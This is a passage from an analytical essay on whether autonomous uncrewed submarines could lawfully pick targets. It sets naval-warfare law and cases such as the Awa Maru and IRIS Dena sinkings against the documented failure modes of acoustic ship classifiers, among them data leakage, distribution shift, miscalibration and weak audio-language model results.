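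Under the San Remo Manual, those who "plan, decide upon or execute" an attack must do everything feasible to limit it to military objectives. They must take all feasible measures to find out whether anything other than a military objective is in the area. They must also choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

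Kraska argues that the law requires only reasonable precautions at sea, which he describes as a lower standard than feasible precautions. He reasons that an attack on a ship is less likely to harm civilians than an attack on land. The US handbook, quoted in Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026), lets commanders consider the need to conserve resources and complete the mission.

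The choice of standard could decide whether a vehicle raises its mast to check a target. Suppose its software puts the probability of a warship at 79 per cent, as in the earlier example, and a look through a camera would probably settle the matter. Under the stricter standard, a commander would need a good reason not to look, such as an enemy aircraft overhead, while under the looser one an ordinary risk of discovery might be enough. The commander of a crewed submarine can also cite the danger to the crew. An autonomous vehicle has nobody aboard, so its owners may have to accept more risk in order to check.

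Neither standard includes a percentage. The duty also falls on people, including the mission's planners, who know what the vehicle can't see. If they send a vehicle without a mast, it is unclear whether "feasible" covers only what that vehicle could do or also what another vessel could have done.

If it is unclear whether a protected vessel is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

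### What a sensor can establish

| Fact | Why it matters | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Type or class | Separates warships from most civilian ships | Sonar, intercepted radar or a camera |
| Nationality | Enemy, neutral and friendly ships differ in status | A flag, a hull number, or a class that only one navy operates |
| Position | Attacks in neutral waters are unlawful | Accurate navigation and an accurate range |
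| Company of warships | Sailing in an enemy convoy can make a merchant ship a target | Sonar tracks over several hours |
| Control by armed forces | Separates an auxiliary from a merchant ship | Ownership records and intelligence |
| Cargo | Military materials can make a merchant ship a target | Intelligence from the port, or a boarding party |
| Response to orders | Refusing to stop can remove protection | Someone who can give the order and observe the response |
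| Safe conduct | Protects a ship on an agreed voyage | A message from headquarters |
| Surrender | Protects a warship | A camera or a radio receiver |

Sonar helps mainly with the facts in the upper part of the table, and it cannot always establish even those. For example, neutral waters include a belt that usually extends 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from a neutral coast. If the vehicle's estimates of its own position and of the target's range could each be wrong by 3 kilometres, a ship that appears to be 5 kilometres outside the belt may be inside it.

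Navies traditionally settled doubts about merchant ships by visit and search. A warship stopped the ship and sent sailors aboard to examine its papers and cargo. If that was unsafe, the warship could send the ship to a port for inspection. An uncrewed submarine has no boarding party, and ordering a ship to stop would reveal the submarine's presence.

An autonomous submarine also cannot look after a merchant crew. A 1936 protocol requires a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship refuses to stop or resists a search. The Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* applies similar reasoning to uncrewed craft that hit two tankers. Nobody appears to have taken the crews or the ships' papers to safety, so the rules on captured ships could not justify the attacks. The attacks were lawful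 only if the tankers were military objectives. Like those craft, an autonomous submarine could usually only attack a merchant ship or let it go, although it could report the ship to a crewed vessel.

### Hard cases

The tanker from the first section could be a naval auxiliary with a merchant hull. If the enemy's navy owns or exclusively controls it, it is a lawful target even when empty. If a private company runs it, it is a merchant ship, but refuelling enemy warships would make it a lawful target. If it is on an ordinary commercial voyage carrying fuel to a neutral country, the San Remo rules would normally protect it.

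Sonar might detect the refuelling, since both ships hold the same course and speed for hours. But they typically sail about 50 metres apart, only a seventh of a degree when seen from 20 kilometres away, so the vehicle would probably track them as one contact. Once the tanker leaves, its sound contains no evidence of the fuel it delivered or of who controls it.

A merchant ship carrying arms is even harder to recognise, because crates of ammunition make no sound. A heavy load makes a ship sit lower in the water, but so would an ordinary cargo such as grain. An enemy merchant ship can become a target by carrying military materials. The San Remo Manual allows an attack on a neutral ship for this reason only when the attacker cannot first bring the people aboard to safety, and the attacker must give a warning if circumstances permit. A submerged vehicle would need reliable intelligence about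 the cargo and a way to confirm that it was following the right ship.

Merchant ships sailing under the protection of enemy warships can become targets for that reason alone, and sonar is better suited to detecting this. Software could look for ships that keep the same distance from a frigate and turn when it turns. In a narrow strait, however, unrelated ships follow the same lane at similar speeds, so a cargo ship three kilometres behind a frigate may have nothing to do with it. The frigate's nationality also matters, because a neutral navy may escort its own country's merchant ships, and that is not grounds for attacking them.

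A fishing boat that reports the positions of warships may be working for the enemy's intelligence service. This is realistic because many Chinese fishing boats and crews belong to a maritime militia, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Law of Naval Warfare and China's Maritime Militia*. A vehicle with an antenna might intercept a boat's transmission, but fishing boats also report their own positions to owners and fisheries authorities. The vehicle can't distinguish these routine reports from reports on warships without reading the message.

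Small coastal fishing boats have special protection. Even if one breaks the conditions of that protection, an attacker must show that it could not divert, capture or otherwise control the boat. The boat's conduct must also be serious enough to make it a military objective, and the expected civilian harm must not be excessive. A patrol boat could often stop such a boat, so an attack by an uncrewed submarine would be hard to justify.

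The law clearly protects a surrendering frigate, but a surrender is difficult to detect by sonar. The US handbook protects a warship that makes a timely, good-faith offer of surrender and conveys it "unambiguously and effectively". The usual signs are a lowered flag, a white flag or a crew taking to the lifeboats, all of which are above the water. A submerged vehicle might hear the engines stop, but warships also stop to listen for submarines. A torpedo travelling at 50 knots takes about six and a half minutes to cover 10 kilometres, so the frigate could also surrender after the launch. Someone would then have to notice in time and be able to turn the torpedo away.

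An attacker might use the word "effectively" to argue that a signal it could not detect was never conveyed. That seems a weak defence for a navy that chose to send a vehicle unable to detect such signals.

A hospital ship is protected but may sound like an ordinary merchant ship. The US Navy's two, Mercy and Comfort, are converted oil tankers, so a sound classifier could well label one "tanker". The Second Geneva Convention requires each side to notify the other of a hospital ship's name, length, tonnage and number of masts and funnels at least ten days before using it. A navy could load that description into the vehicle, but most of it would be useful only with a camera. If a hospital ship breaks the rules, an attacker must first warn it and, where appropriate, give it time to comply, and may attack only as a last resort.

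### An underwater signal for hospital ships

The Second Geneva Convention requires hospital ships to be white on the outside and recommends "the most modern methods" of identification, according to *Means of identification for protected medical transports* (1994). A submarine that is only listening cannot detect white paint. In 1986 the ICRC told an international Red Cross conference that the protection of medical ships depended largely on the technical means available to identify them, and the conference agreed that these means had to keep up with technical progress. *Underwater acoustic identification of hospital ships* (Eberlin, 1988) discusses the proposal that a hospital ship should identify itself to submarines by sound.

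Annex I of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains identification rules. The version amended in 1993 includes an underwater signal. A ship transmits the letters YYY in Morse code, followed by its call sign, at a frequency such as 5,000 hertz. A country that wants to use the signal must tell the other parties and confirm the frequency.

The signal remains optional, and no hospital ship is publicly known to have used it in a war. Just Security notes that neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the protocol.

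Physics would not be the main obstacle. If the ship transmitted at an illustrative 180 dB, the signal would lose about 86 dB over 20 kilometres through spherical spreading and roughly another 6 dB through absorption. An array should easily pick up the remaining 88 dB or so in ordinary conditions. Recognising a known Morse signal is also much simpler than recognising a ship from its engine noise.

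A warship could also transmit the signal, although the law forbids warships to pose as hospital ships. Because hospital ships do not have to transmit it, a vehicle could never treat silence as evidence that a ship was not one.

### A protected ship mistaken for a destroyer

The Japanese ship Awa Maru shows how a submarine can attack a ship its own headquarters has promised to spare. In 1945 the United States guaranteed it safe passage because it was carrying relief supplies for Allied prisoners of war. On 1 April the American submarine Queenfish detected it by radar in thick fog in the Taiwan Strait. The ship's speed and small radar echo led the submarine's captain, Charles Loughlin, to take it for a destroyer. He fired four torpedoes and sank it. More than 2,000 people died, and the submarine rescued one survivor.

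The ship carried illuminated white crosses, but fog hid them. Headquarters had radioed its submarines to let the ship pass, and a court martial later convicted Loughlin of negligence. The Newport Manual's second edition also cites the sinking as negligent, according to the Lieber Institute, whose summary misdates the sinking to 1944.

The radar contact was real and its speed was plausible for a destroyer. The error came in inferring the type of ship from those measurements, and nobody connected the contact with the protected voyage. An autonomous submarine could make the same mistake even with a perfect list of protected ships, because it would still have to match a sound to one of them.

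A rule based on location would be safer, because the submarine would not have to recognize the protected vessel. It could hold fire along the agreed route for as long as the safe conduct lasted. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina similarly agreed on a neutral area at sea for hospital ships, known as the Red Cross Box.

### The sinking of IRIS Dena

On 4 March 2026 an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena south of Sri Lanka with a Mk 48 torpedo, the type that Excalibur later launched. The attack is a useful example because people disagreed about whether it was lawful, even though almost nobody disputed that the ship was an Iranian warship. It did not test autonomous targeting, because the submarine had a crew.

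The frigate was returning from a naval exercise in India. Rescuers saved 32 people, and reports of the number aboard range from about 130 to 180. gCaptain's *U.S. Submarine Torpedoes Iranian Frigate in Indian Ocean* (2026) puts the sinking 40 to 44 nautical miles south of the port of Galle, while Just Security puts it roughly 20 nautical miles from the coast. Both positions are outside Sri Lanka's neutral waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast.

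American officials presented the sinking as an ordinary act of war. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the warship "thought it was safe in international waters", according to ABC News' *US sub sinks Iranian ship by torpedo in Indian Ocean* (2026). He called the ship the "Soleimani", while Sri Lanka identified it as the Dena. The name hardly affects the legal question, because any Iranian warship would have had the same status.

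Iran's deputy foreign minister said the frigate had been on a ceremonial visit and was unarmed. On 1 October 2026, *‘We are not armed’* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported an Iranian judicial official's claim that a recording of the ship's last communications supports this. The claim lacks independent confirmation. According to *Strike on Iranian Frigate Triggers Debate Over Law, Morality and Congressional Authority* (2026), no official source on either side had confirmed shortly after the sinking whether the ship's weapons were loaded. *Was US legally right in sinking Iranian ship?* (2026), in The Indian Express, said the frigate probably carried basic defensive weapons.

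Most published legal analysis treats whether the IRIS Dena was armed as irrelevant. The definition of a warship does not require weapons, and Just Security concludes that a navy may attack an enemy warship without warning, even far from the main fighting. Kraska also considers the Dena a lawful target in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* (2026). The independence of these two sources is limited, since Kraska works for the US Naval War College and Just Security's disclaimer suggests that its writers have official American ties. But Parker, an Australian academic, reaches the same conclusion in *A Torpedo in the Trade Lanes* (2026). Even if the recording is genuine, stating that the ship was unarmed would not amount to offering to surrender.

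USI of India's *Sinking of IRIS Dena and Rules* is more critical. It cites the duty to take precautions, and objects that Sri Lanka received no warning and that the submarine tried no alternative to sinking the ship. This is a weak objection to the choice of target, because the precautions exist mainly to protect civilians and no civilian ship appears to have been at risk.

A stronger objection concerns the war itself. Sudhir Pillai, a retired Indian rear admiral cited by The Indian Express, argues that force against a foreign warship on the high seas is presumptively unlawful unless it is self-defence or part of an armed conflict. LiveLaw's *Sinking A Warship, Testing A Charter* distinguishes the law on whether a country may go to war from the law on whom it may attack once a war has begun. The frigate could have been a lawful target under the second even if the United States had broken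 the first. No sensor on a submarine could provide evidence about whether the United States had gone to war lawfully.

A ship's legal status can change quickly. The frigate left India on 25 February, and the war began a few days later. Its hull, engines and propellers were the same throughout, but it had become a target. If a submerged vehicle were out of contact when a war started or a ceasefire ended one, it would not register the change until it received a message. If it missed a ceasefire message, it could identify a ship correctly and still attack it unlawfully.

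The parties to a conflict must also take all possible measures to rescue the shipwrecked. If a rescue would endanger the submarine too much or prevent it from completing its mission, the US handbook requires it to report the survivors' position at the first opportunity. Just Security found no breach in this case because the frigate sent a distress call and Sri Lanka responded quickly. A vehicle the size of Excalibur could not take survivors aboard, so it would mainly help by reporting their position, which could reveal its own.

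### Whether a machine could distinguish lawfully

The case against letting such a vehicle choose its own targets can be set out in five steps:

1. A navy may attack only military objectives and must take the required steps to check.
2. Whether a ship is a military objective often depends on its control, cargo or conduct.
3. A submerged vehicle's sensors reveal little about any of these.
4. The link to the surface is too slow for people to supply the missing facts in time.
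5. A vehicle that chose its own targets would therefore attack ships without an adequate check, which would be unlawful.

The duty to check is well established, and the dispute over whether precautions must be feasible or reasonable affects only how much checking is enough. The claim that status depends on conduct is strong for merchant ships and fishing boats but weaker for warships, where the attacker mainly has to establish that the ship has not surrendered. The claim about sensors holds for sonar but is weaker for a vehicle that raises a camera.

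The slow link is less of a problem because people can supply much of the information before departure, including which classes of ship the enemy operates, which ships have safe conduct and which areas to avoid. This information can't cover later events, such as a ship's surrender or a new charter.

The conclusion therefore follows for a vehicle that is free to attack merchant ships, but it is less convincing for one ordered to attack only certain warships. The law does not require certainty, and the crew of a submarine in fog may have little more information than an autonomous vehicle would. Whether a human must approve each attack is a separate question that depends on rules about control over weapons.

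Some think the task is easier at sea than on land because the ocean is open, few civilians are there and the list of possible targets is short. Much of the legal basis for this view comes from Kraska, though he was not writing about autonomous target selection. He argues that people live on land but only visit the sea, and that naval forces attack ships and aircraft instead of individuals. In his view, a commander who attacks a warship must weigh the expected harm to civilians nearby but not to civilians on board.

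That makes an attack on a correctly chosen target less likely to harm civilians, but it does little to prevent an attack on the wrong ship. Few civilians live at sea, but most ships there are civilian, as the North Sea count showed. A mistaken attack would also endanger everyone aboard, which can mean thousands of people on a large passenger ship.

Operating in the open ocean makes the classifier's alarms more reliable if there is less merchant traffic there. In the earlier example, one contact in 100 was a warship and 16 per cent of the alarms were correct. If the navy sent the same vehicle to an area where one contact in five was a warship, 83 per cent would be correct, and the rest would still come from merchant ships. Declaring a war zone would not remove the problem, because under the San Remo Manual the same law applies inside the zone as outside it.

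A narrow target list is the most promising option. An order to attack only submerged submarines, as the CAPTOR mine was designed to do, would exclude virtually all merchant ships, but the vehicle would still have to distinguish enemy submarines from neutral and friendly ones. An order to attack a particular class of frigate would remove most questions about cargo and control. However, the vehicle might still fail to detect a surrender, and the lawfulness of each attack would depend heavily on how often the software mistakes another ship for that class of frigate.

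## How automatic recognition fails without an adversary

No public test measures how often software mistakes another ship for a particular class of frigate, but tests on civilian ships show what causes such mistakes. Ordinary conditions at sea and imperfect testing are enough to cause the failures in the table, though an adversary can add deliberate deception.

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
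| Data leakage | Test data overlap with training data, so the published score is too high |
| Distribution shift | Conditions at sea differ from those in the training data |
| Unknown class | The ship belongs to a type that is missing from the software's list |
| Multipath echoes | One ship's sound arrives by several routes and interferes with itself |
| Overlapping vessels | The sounds of several ships arrive together |
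| Misplaced confidence | The software's scores are higher than its share of correct answers |

Unlike the other faults, data leakage is in the test rather than in the recognition. It matters most to anyone judging the technology from outside, because it can hide all the others.

### Data leakage

Researchers usually report accuracy or macro F1. For one class, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + false alarms + misses)

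and macro F1 is the average over all classes. Suppose a test contains 95 merchant ships and 5 warships, and a program labels everything "merchant". Its accuracy is 95 per cent. Its F1 is 0.97 for merchant ships and 0 for warships, so its macro F1 is only 0.49.

Leakage often occurs when researchers cut recordings into clips before separating the training data from the test data. The 609 usable recordings in DeepShip, the Canadian set with four ship types, average about four minutes and 40 seconds, or 56 five-second clips. If a researcher puts a random 80 per cent of these clips in the training set, about 96 per cent of the test clips will have an immediate neighbour there, with the same ship, distance and background noise. A network can then score well by matching clips to their neighbours, without learning what tankers have in common.

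In September 2026, Soti, Sone and colleagues examined this problem in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* after getting a result that looked too good. Their small network reached a macro F1 of 0.99 on ShipsEar, the Spanish set, with its types grouped into five classes. A much simpler classifier did almost as well. Their copy of ShipsEar came already split into 1,778 training clips and 445 test clips, with too little information to trace each clip to its recording, so they could not verify that the two groups were independent. They had also used the test clips to choose settings, which can raise a score further.

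They then used DeepShip, where they could assign whole recordings to training, validation or test before cutting them into segments. Researchers use validation data to choose settings and keep the test data for the end. Macro F1 on the test data now ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, depending on how the software turned sound into a picture. The 0.72 slightly overstates performance because it is the best of six test results. A developer would have chosen the version that did best in validation, which scored 0.67 on the test data.

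The fall from 0.99 to 0.72 does not measure leakage alone, because the two sets have different classes, sites and amounts of sound, and Soti and colleagues used a different network on each. They also warn against ranking their results directly against other published scores, such as 94.6 and 97.5 per cent accuracy on DeepShip, because the studies that reported them divided and processed the data differently.

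Their attempt to reproduce a published result is more direct evidence of a problem. Another team had reported 95.13 per cent accuracy on DeepShip with a standard network called ResNet18. Soti and colleagues followed the published description as closely as they could, with three-second clips and no recording shared between training and test data. After 40 passes through the training data, the network had largely memorised its examples, labelling 99.47 per cent of the training clips correctly but only 62.13 per cent of those it had not trained on.

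This does not prove that leakage produced the original figure. The publication leaves out several details of the method, and Soti and colleagues say they cannot attribute the gap to any single cause. They also used the held-out score to decide when to stop, so they treat 62.13 per cent as a diagnostic result, not an unbiased estimate.

A larger network, ResNet18, did not help. It has 11.17 million adjustable numbers, about 71 times as many as the study's small network, yet in a matched comparison its best validation macro F1 was 0.61, against 0.65 for the small network. The smaller network suits an uncrewed vehicle with little power to spare, and some of the study's simpler classifiers ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. But the result also means that adding computing power will not fix the problem by itself.

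Even if all the clips from each recording stay in one group, DeepShip's 609 recordings come from only 265 ships, so a network can learn the sound of one particular tug and then be tested on another recording of it. Hashemi and colleagues measured this effect by training the same network on DeepShip twice, once with recordings divided at random and once with all of each ship's recordings in one group. The table compares their results with the other DeepShip tests. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the result for a network first trained on human speech. Huang, Zhou and colleagues probably shuffled individual clips before dividing them, because their clip counts split so exactly into 80, 10 and 10 per cent for each class.

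| DeepShip test | What training and test data could share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Probably recordings and ships | 99.3% accuracy, F1 0.99 |
| Soti and colleagues | Ships | F1 0.72 at most |
| Hashemi and colleagues, recordings divided at random | Ships | F1 0.70 |
| Hashemi and colleagues, ships kept apart | Neither | F1 0.56 |

The teams used different methods, so only the last two rows are a controlled comparison. But Soti and colleagues' 0.72 is close to what Hashemi and colleagues got with the same kind of split, so it may well overstate performance on ships that weren't in the training data.

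The effect was larger on VTUAD, another dataset from the same Canadian waters, which researchers commonly split by shuffling one-second clips. F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.28 when Hashemi and colleagues kept the same ship from appearing in both the training and test data. On their own UniqueShip data, it fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Leakage also changed which network scored best, though by a narrow margin, so a navy that relied on a leaky test could buy the wrong system. Tyagi's duplicate recordings, described earlier, show that files with different numbers can contain the same data.

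Whether a ship that appears in both the training and test data counts as leakage depends on the intended use. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) divides DeepShip by date, with recordings up to November 2017 for training and later ones for testing. Almost 60 per cent of the test samples come from new ships, and the rest come from ships in the training data. This is a fair test of a classifier for a harbour that the same ferries and tugs use every week. It would be a fair test for a submarine only if the navy had already recorded a similar share of the ships the submarine was likely to meet.

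### Distribution shift

A classifier can pass a properly run test and still fail when the conditions of use differ from those it was trained on, such as in a new sea, with a different hydrophone or in worse weather. This difference is called distribution shift.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training networks on DeepShip and then running them, without further training, on 30 ShipsEar recordings of passenger ships. Three ordinary networks that had scored 92 to 96 per cent on DeepShip fell to between 53 and 70 per cent. The network first trained on human speech scored 80 per cent on five-second clips and 97 per cent on whole recordings.

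The 97 per cent figure represents 29 correct classifications out of 30 recordings, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 per cent. The test also contained only passenger ships. A network that labelled most ships "passenger ship" would score well on it, and the test could not measure how often that network would mislabel cargo ships. The equivalent for an armed vehicle would be a test that contained only warships.

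Public recordings cover a narrow range of conditions. According to *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition*, 65 of the 90 ShipsEar recordings come from ships less than 50 metres away, and only one comes from a ship beyond 200 metres. The water is at most 20 metres deep, and no recorded wind speed exceeds 18 kilometres per hour, a gentle breeze. Even within these limits, the same passenger ship's spectrogram varies between recordings. Wind adds stripes of noise, and greater distance and depth weaken the high frequencies.

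Part of the loss at high frequencies comes from seawater, which absorbs roughly 1 dB per kilometre at 10,000 hertz but less than a tenth of that at 1,000 hertz. If the 150 dB ship from the earlier example is 18 kilometres away, absorption weakens its sound near 10,000 hertz by about 18 dB on top of the spreading loss, but leaves its low tones almost unaffected. A network that learned to recognise ships from a hiss near 10,000 hertz would lose that evidence at long range.

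Hashemi and colleagues, however, found that within 2 kilometres of the hydrophone, distance alone was almost useless for predicting whether their network would label a clip correctly. The ship's length and speed were better predictors. But 2 kilometres is about a ninth of the range at which the vehicle might detect such a ship, so the result is weak evidence about the distances that matter to a submarine.

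War would bring a further shift, because ships might sail faster, run different machinery or have damaged propellers.

### Ships that are not on the list

A classifier with a fixed list of ship types divides its scores among those types, even when the ship belongs to none of them. Better data on those types or a larger network would not change this.

Suppose the four-class network from the earlier example hears a frigate. An ideal observer who knew about frigates might conclude that the sound is 90 per cent likely to come from a frigate, 8 per cent from a tanker, 1 per cent from a cargo ship and 0.5 per cent each from a tug and a passenger ship. The classifier has no place for the first figure, so it divides the remaining 10 per cent among the types it knows:

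score for tanker = 8 / (8 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.80

The score is the correct probability that the contact is a tanker, assuming it is one of the four types. An operator would probably read it as an 80 per cent chance overall, when the true chance is 8 per cent.

The softmax formula adds to the problem because it uses only the differences between the network's numbers. In the earlier example, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 gave a tanker score of 0.64, and −5, −6, −7 and −8 would give the same score. If low numbers mean that the sound matches none of the classes well, softmax discards that information.

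The mistake is most dangerous when the missing type is civilian. If the list includes frigates but not cable-laying ships, the software has to label a cable layer as something else, and "frigate" may be the closest match.

Open-set recognition allows the answer "none of these". Software can, for example, measure how far a new sound lies from all its training examples and reject it beyond a certain distance. In choosing that distance, the designer faces the same trade-off as in Tyagi's test of individual ships, where balancing wrong acceptances against wrong rejections meant accepting about a quarter of the wrong matches. Adding an "other" class helps only with sounds that resemble its training examples.

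### Multipath echoes

Sound from a ship usually reaches a submarine both directly and by reflecting off the surface or the seabed. The reflected sound arrives slightly later, so the two strengthen each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. This interference is called the Lloyd's mirror effect when the reflection comes from the surface.

Far from the ship, the extra length of the surface path is approximately

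extra distance ≈ 2 × source depth × receiver depth / range

Sound from a propeller reaches the vehicle both directly and by reflection from the sea surface. If the propeller is 5 metres deep and the vehicle is 100 metres deep and 2 kilometres away, the reflected path is 0.5 metres longer. Reflection turns the wave upside down, so the two arrivals cancel when the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so the lowest frequency that cancels is 1,500 / 0.5, or 3,000 hertz.

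| Range | Extra distance | Lowest cancelled frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 m | 1,500 Hz |
| 2 km | 0.5 m | 3,000 Hz |
| 5 km | 0.2 m | 7,500 Hz |

As the ship moves, these gaps trace curved bands across the spectrogram. The shape of the bands depends on the ship's position relative to the hydrophone, so a network could learn to identify a ship by its typical route past one hydrophone instead of by a property of the ship itself.

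*Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (Domingos, Santos and colleagues, December 2025) describes an attempt to remove the echoes before classification. An echo puts regular ripples in a sound's spectrum. The method takes the logarithm of the spectrum and applies an inverse Fourier transform, which turns the ripples into a peak at the echo's delay. A filter then weakens peaks that change as the ship moves, and the software converts the result back into a spectrogram.

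The researchers first tested the filter on 30 recordings of idling aircraft to which they had added simulated motion and echoes. The filter brought the spectrum closer to the original. They then classified recordings of real ships from DeepShip and a larger version of VTUAD with ten ship types. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

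| Data and method of division | Original sound | Filtered sound alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip, different parts of each recording | 78.1 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| DeepShip, whole recordings apart | 66.5 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| VTUAD v2, different parts of each recording | 79.7 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| VTUAD v2, whole recordings apart | 51.5 | 50.6 | 52.4 |

Filtering alone gave no consistent benefit. Domingos and colleagues explain that the echoes also carry information about the depth of the sound source, which is related to the ship's size, so removing them removes evidence as well. Giving the network both versions helped, but the gain was only about one point when they kept whole recordings apart. (Their conclusion gives gains of 3.46 and 3.29 points for the easier test, which do not match the 2.28 and 2.62 in their own results table.)

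Dividing the data differently affected the score far more than the filter did. Putting each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set lowered the score on the original sound by about 12 points for DeepShip and 28 for VTUAD. A navy comparing two filters on data that shares recordings between the sets could therefore choose between small improvements and overlook a much larger error.

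### Several ships at once

Researchers usually leave out recordings that contain more than one ship, because they want a single correct label for each clip. DeepShip recordings end when a second ship comes within 2 kilometres. Hashemi and colleagues also excluded sound from multiple ships from UniqueShip, and acknowledge that models trained on it do not address the multi-ship cases that occur in real use.

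Recordings often contain several ships, as do 23 per cent of the hours that Cao and colleagues labelled for ONCship, another Canadian dataset. A submarine that hears loud ships 18 kilometres away listens over 81 times the area of a circle with a 2-kilometre radius. A long array can offset most of this increase, since a beam 6 degrees wide covers only a sixtieth of the full circle. A short array along the hull can't form such narrow beams at low frequencies, so its beams would often contain more than one ship.

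The mixed sounds of different ships can convincingly resemble the sound of a ship that does not exist. Suppose one ship has a blade rate of 10 hertz and another 12 hertz. Both frequencies are multiples of 2 hertz, so an analyst or a program could take them for the fifth and sixth harmonics of a single shaft turning twice a second. Only further evidence, such as different bearings or the two frequencies shifting independently, would reveal the mistake.

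Some researchers try to separate the sounds of different ships before classifying them. *Simultaneous source separation of unknown numbers of single-channel underwater acoustic signals* (2022) describes an experiment that combined ShipsEar recordings of up to three ship types, each cut to 200 milliseconds. These artificial mixtures are useful for testing because the correct separation is known. But a 200-millisecond clip is too short to distinguish frequencies less than about 5 hertz apart, or to capture even half a turn of a shaft that turns twice a second. Real mixtures are also more complicated because each ship's sound follows its own paths through the water. *Passive Underwater Acoustic Signal Separation based on Feature Decoupling Dual-path Network* (2025) lists multipath and change over time among the reasons ships are harder to separate than voices.

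### Audio-language models

A general-purpose model that answers questions about sound has learned from a huge variety of audio, so it might seem to avoid the problem of small training sets. *UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, October 2026) tested the nine open models mentioned earlier and examined their errors.

UA-Bench contains 375,051 simulated clips in 13 classes, of which three are sonar pulses, five are communication signals and five are vessel types, including "naval vessel" and "underwater vehicle". Sun and colleagues generated each sound from known properties, such as shaft rate and blade count, and simulated its path through water using temperature and salinity profiles from the northern South China Sea. They tested the models on 2,600 clips, 200 from each class, without extra training. Each model first had to classify the source as transmitting on purpose or just making noise,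 and then identify the exact class.

Five of the nine models did worse than the 7.7 per cent expected from random guessing. Sun and colleagues repeated every question with a silent recording of the same length to see whether the models used the sound.

| Model | Correct class with the sound | Correct class with silence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.1% | 8.4% |
| MiDashengLM-7B | 10.3% | 10.3% |
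| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B-IT | 2.0% | 1.7% |

MiDashengLM was equally accurate with sound and with silence, and Voxtral-Mini was slightly more accurate with silence. On the easier first question, Audio-Flamingo-Next was almost 30 percentage points more accurate with sound than with silence, but its gain in identifying the exact class was only 2.3 points.

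Qwen2.5-Omni correctly labelled 91.5 per cent of the naval vessels. Over all five vessel types, however, it was right only 19.8 per cent of the time, which means it correctly labelled fewer than 2 per cent of the clips from the other four types. A program that calls almost every vessel "naval" will identify nearly all the warships, but it will also mistake fishing boats for warships.

The models' explanations also sounded more competent than their answers were. Gemma-4-12B-IT had the lowest accuracy of the nine, partly because it often replied that it had received no audio. When it did explain a choice, 88 per cent of its explanations used technical terms that fitted the class it had chosen. A supervisor who received such an explanation over a slow link could easily mistake it for evidence.

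These results do not rule out language models for sonar. The test used simulated sounds, so it doesn't measure how the models would perform on real ships. Sun and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, and training on underwater sound could improve the scores, as the specialised system from Zhang and colleagues suggests. But the test clips were easier than average in one respect, because Sun and colleagues drew the ship sounds from those with the strongest tones in each class.

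### When "95% warship" does not mean 95 per cent

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match its share of correct answers. Of 1,000 contacts that a calibrated system scores "95% warship", about 950 should be warships. The softmax formula does not ensure calibration.

A calibrated system can become miscalibrated when it moves to waters with a different mix of ships. Suppose a navy tests its software on equal numbers of warships and merchant ships, and 95 of every 100 contacts that the software scores as 95 per cent likely to be warships are warships. That score is then as strong a piece of evidence as the alarm in the earlier base-rate example. If the software and the ships' sounds stay the same but only one contact in 100 at sea is a warship, about 16 of every 100 contacts with that score would be warships and 84 would be merchant ships.

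Memorising training data can also make a network overconfident. A network that gets almost every training example right usually learns to give scores close to 1, and it may keep doing so on ships it often mislabels. The network that Soti and colleagues trained in their reproduction was right on 62 per cent of held-out clips. Their paper does not give the network's scores. As an illustration, if it had scored every clip at 95 per cent, 38 of every 100 labels would have been wrong instead of the expected 5. The papers by Hashemi, Huang and Domingos and their colleagues do not report how well scores matched accuracy either.

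Engineers can measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its answers that were correct.

| Scores | Contacts | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 24, or 60% | 35 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 36, or 60% | 10 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of contacts, is 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10, or 20 points. In this example, classifications with high scores are also no more likely to be correct than those with moderate scores, so raising the attack threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would make the vehicle attack less often but no more accurately.

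A common correction, called temperature scaling, divides the network's numbers by a constant before the softmax step. Dividing 3, 2, 1 and 0 by two lowers the tanker score from 0.64 to 0.46. The ranking stays the same, so the correction lowers the software's confidence scores without improving its accuracy. Engineers choose the constant from test data, so the corrected scores can still be wrong if conditions at sea differ from those in the data.

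Soti and colleagues' results support the earlier point that listening for longer has limited benefit. They ran one DeepShip test on a simpler classifier five times, dividing the recordings differently each time. Its average macro F1 was 0.62 for single clips and 0.70 when they combined the clips from each recording. Independent errors would have largely cancelled out over dozens of clips, so the classifier probably repeated the same mistake through much of a recording.

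### Sweden's submarine hunts

Human analysts can also wrongly assign an unfamiliar sound to a familiar category. In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near the Swedish naval base at Karlskrona, and Sweden spent more than a decade searching its coastal waters for others. During that search, the navy recorded many sounds that its analysts attributed to submarines.

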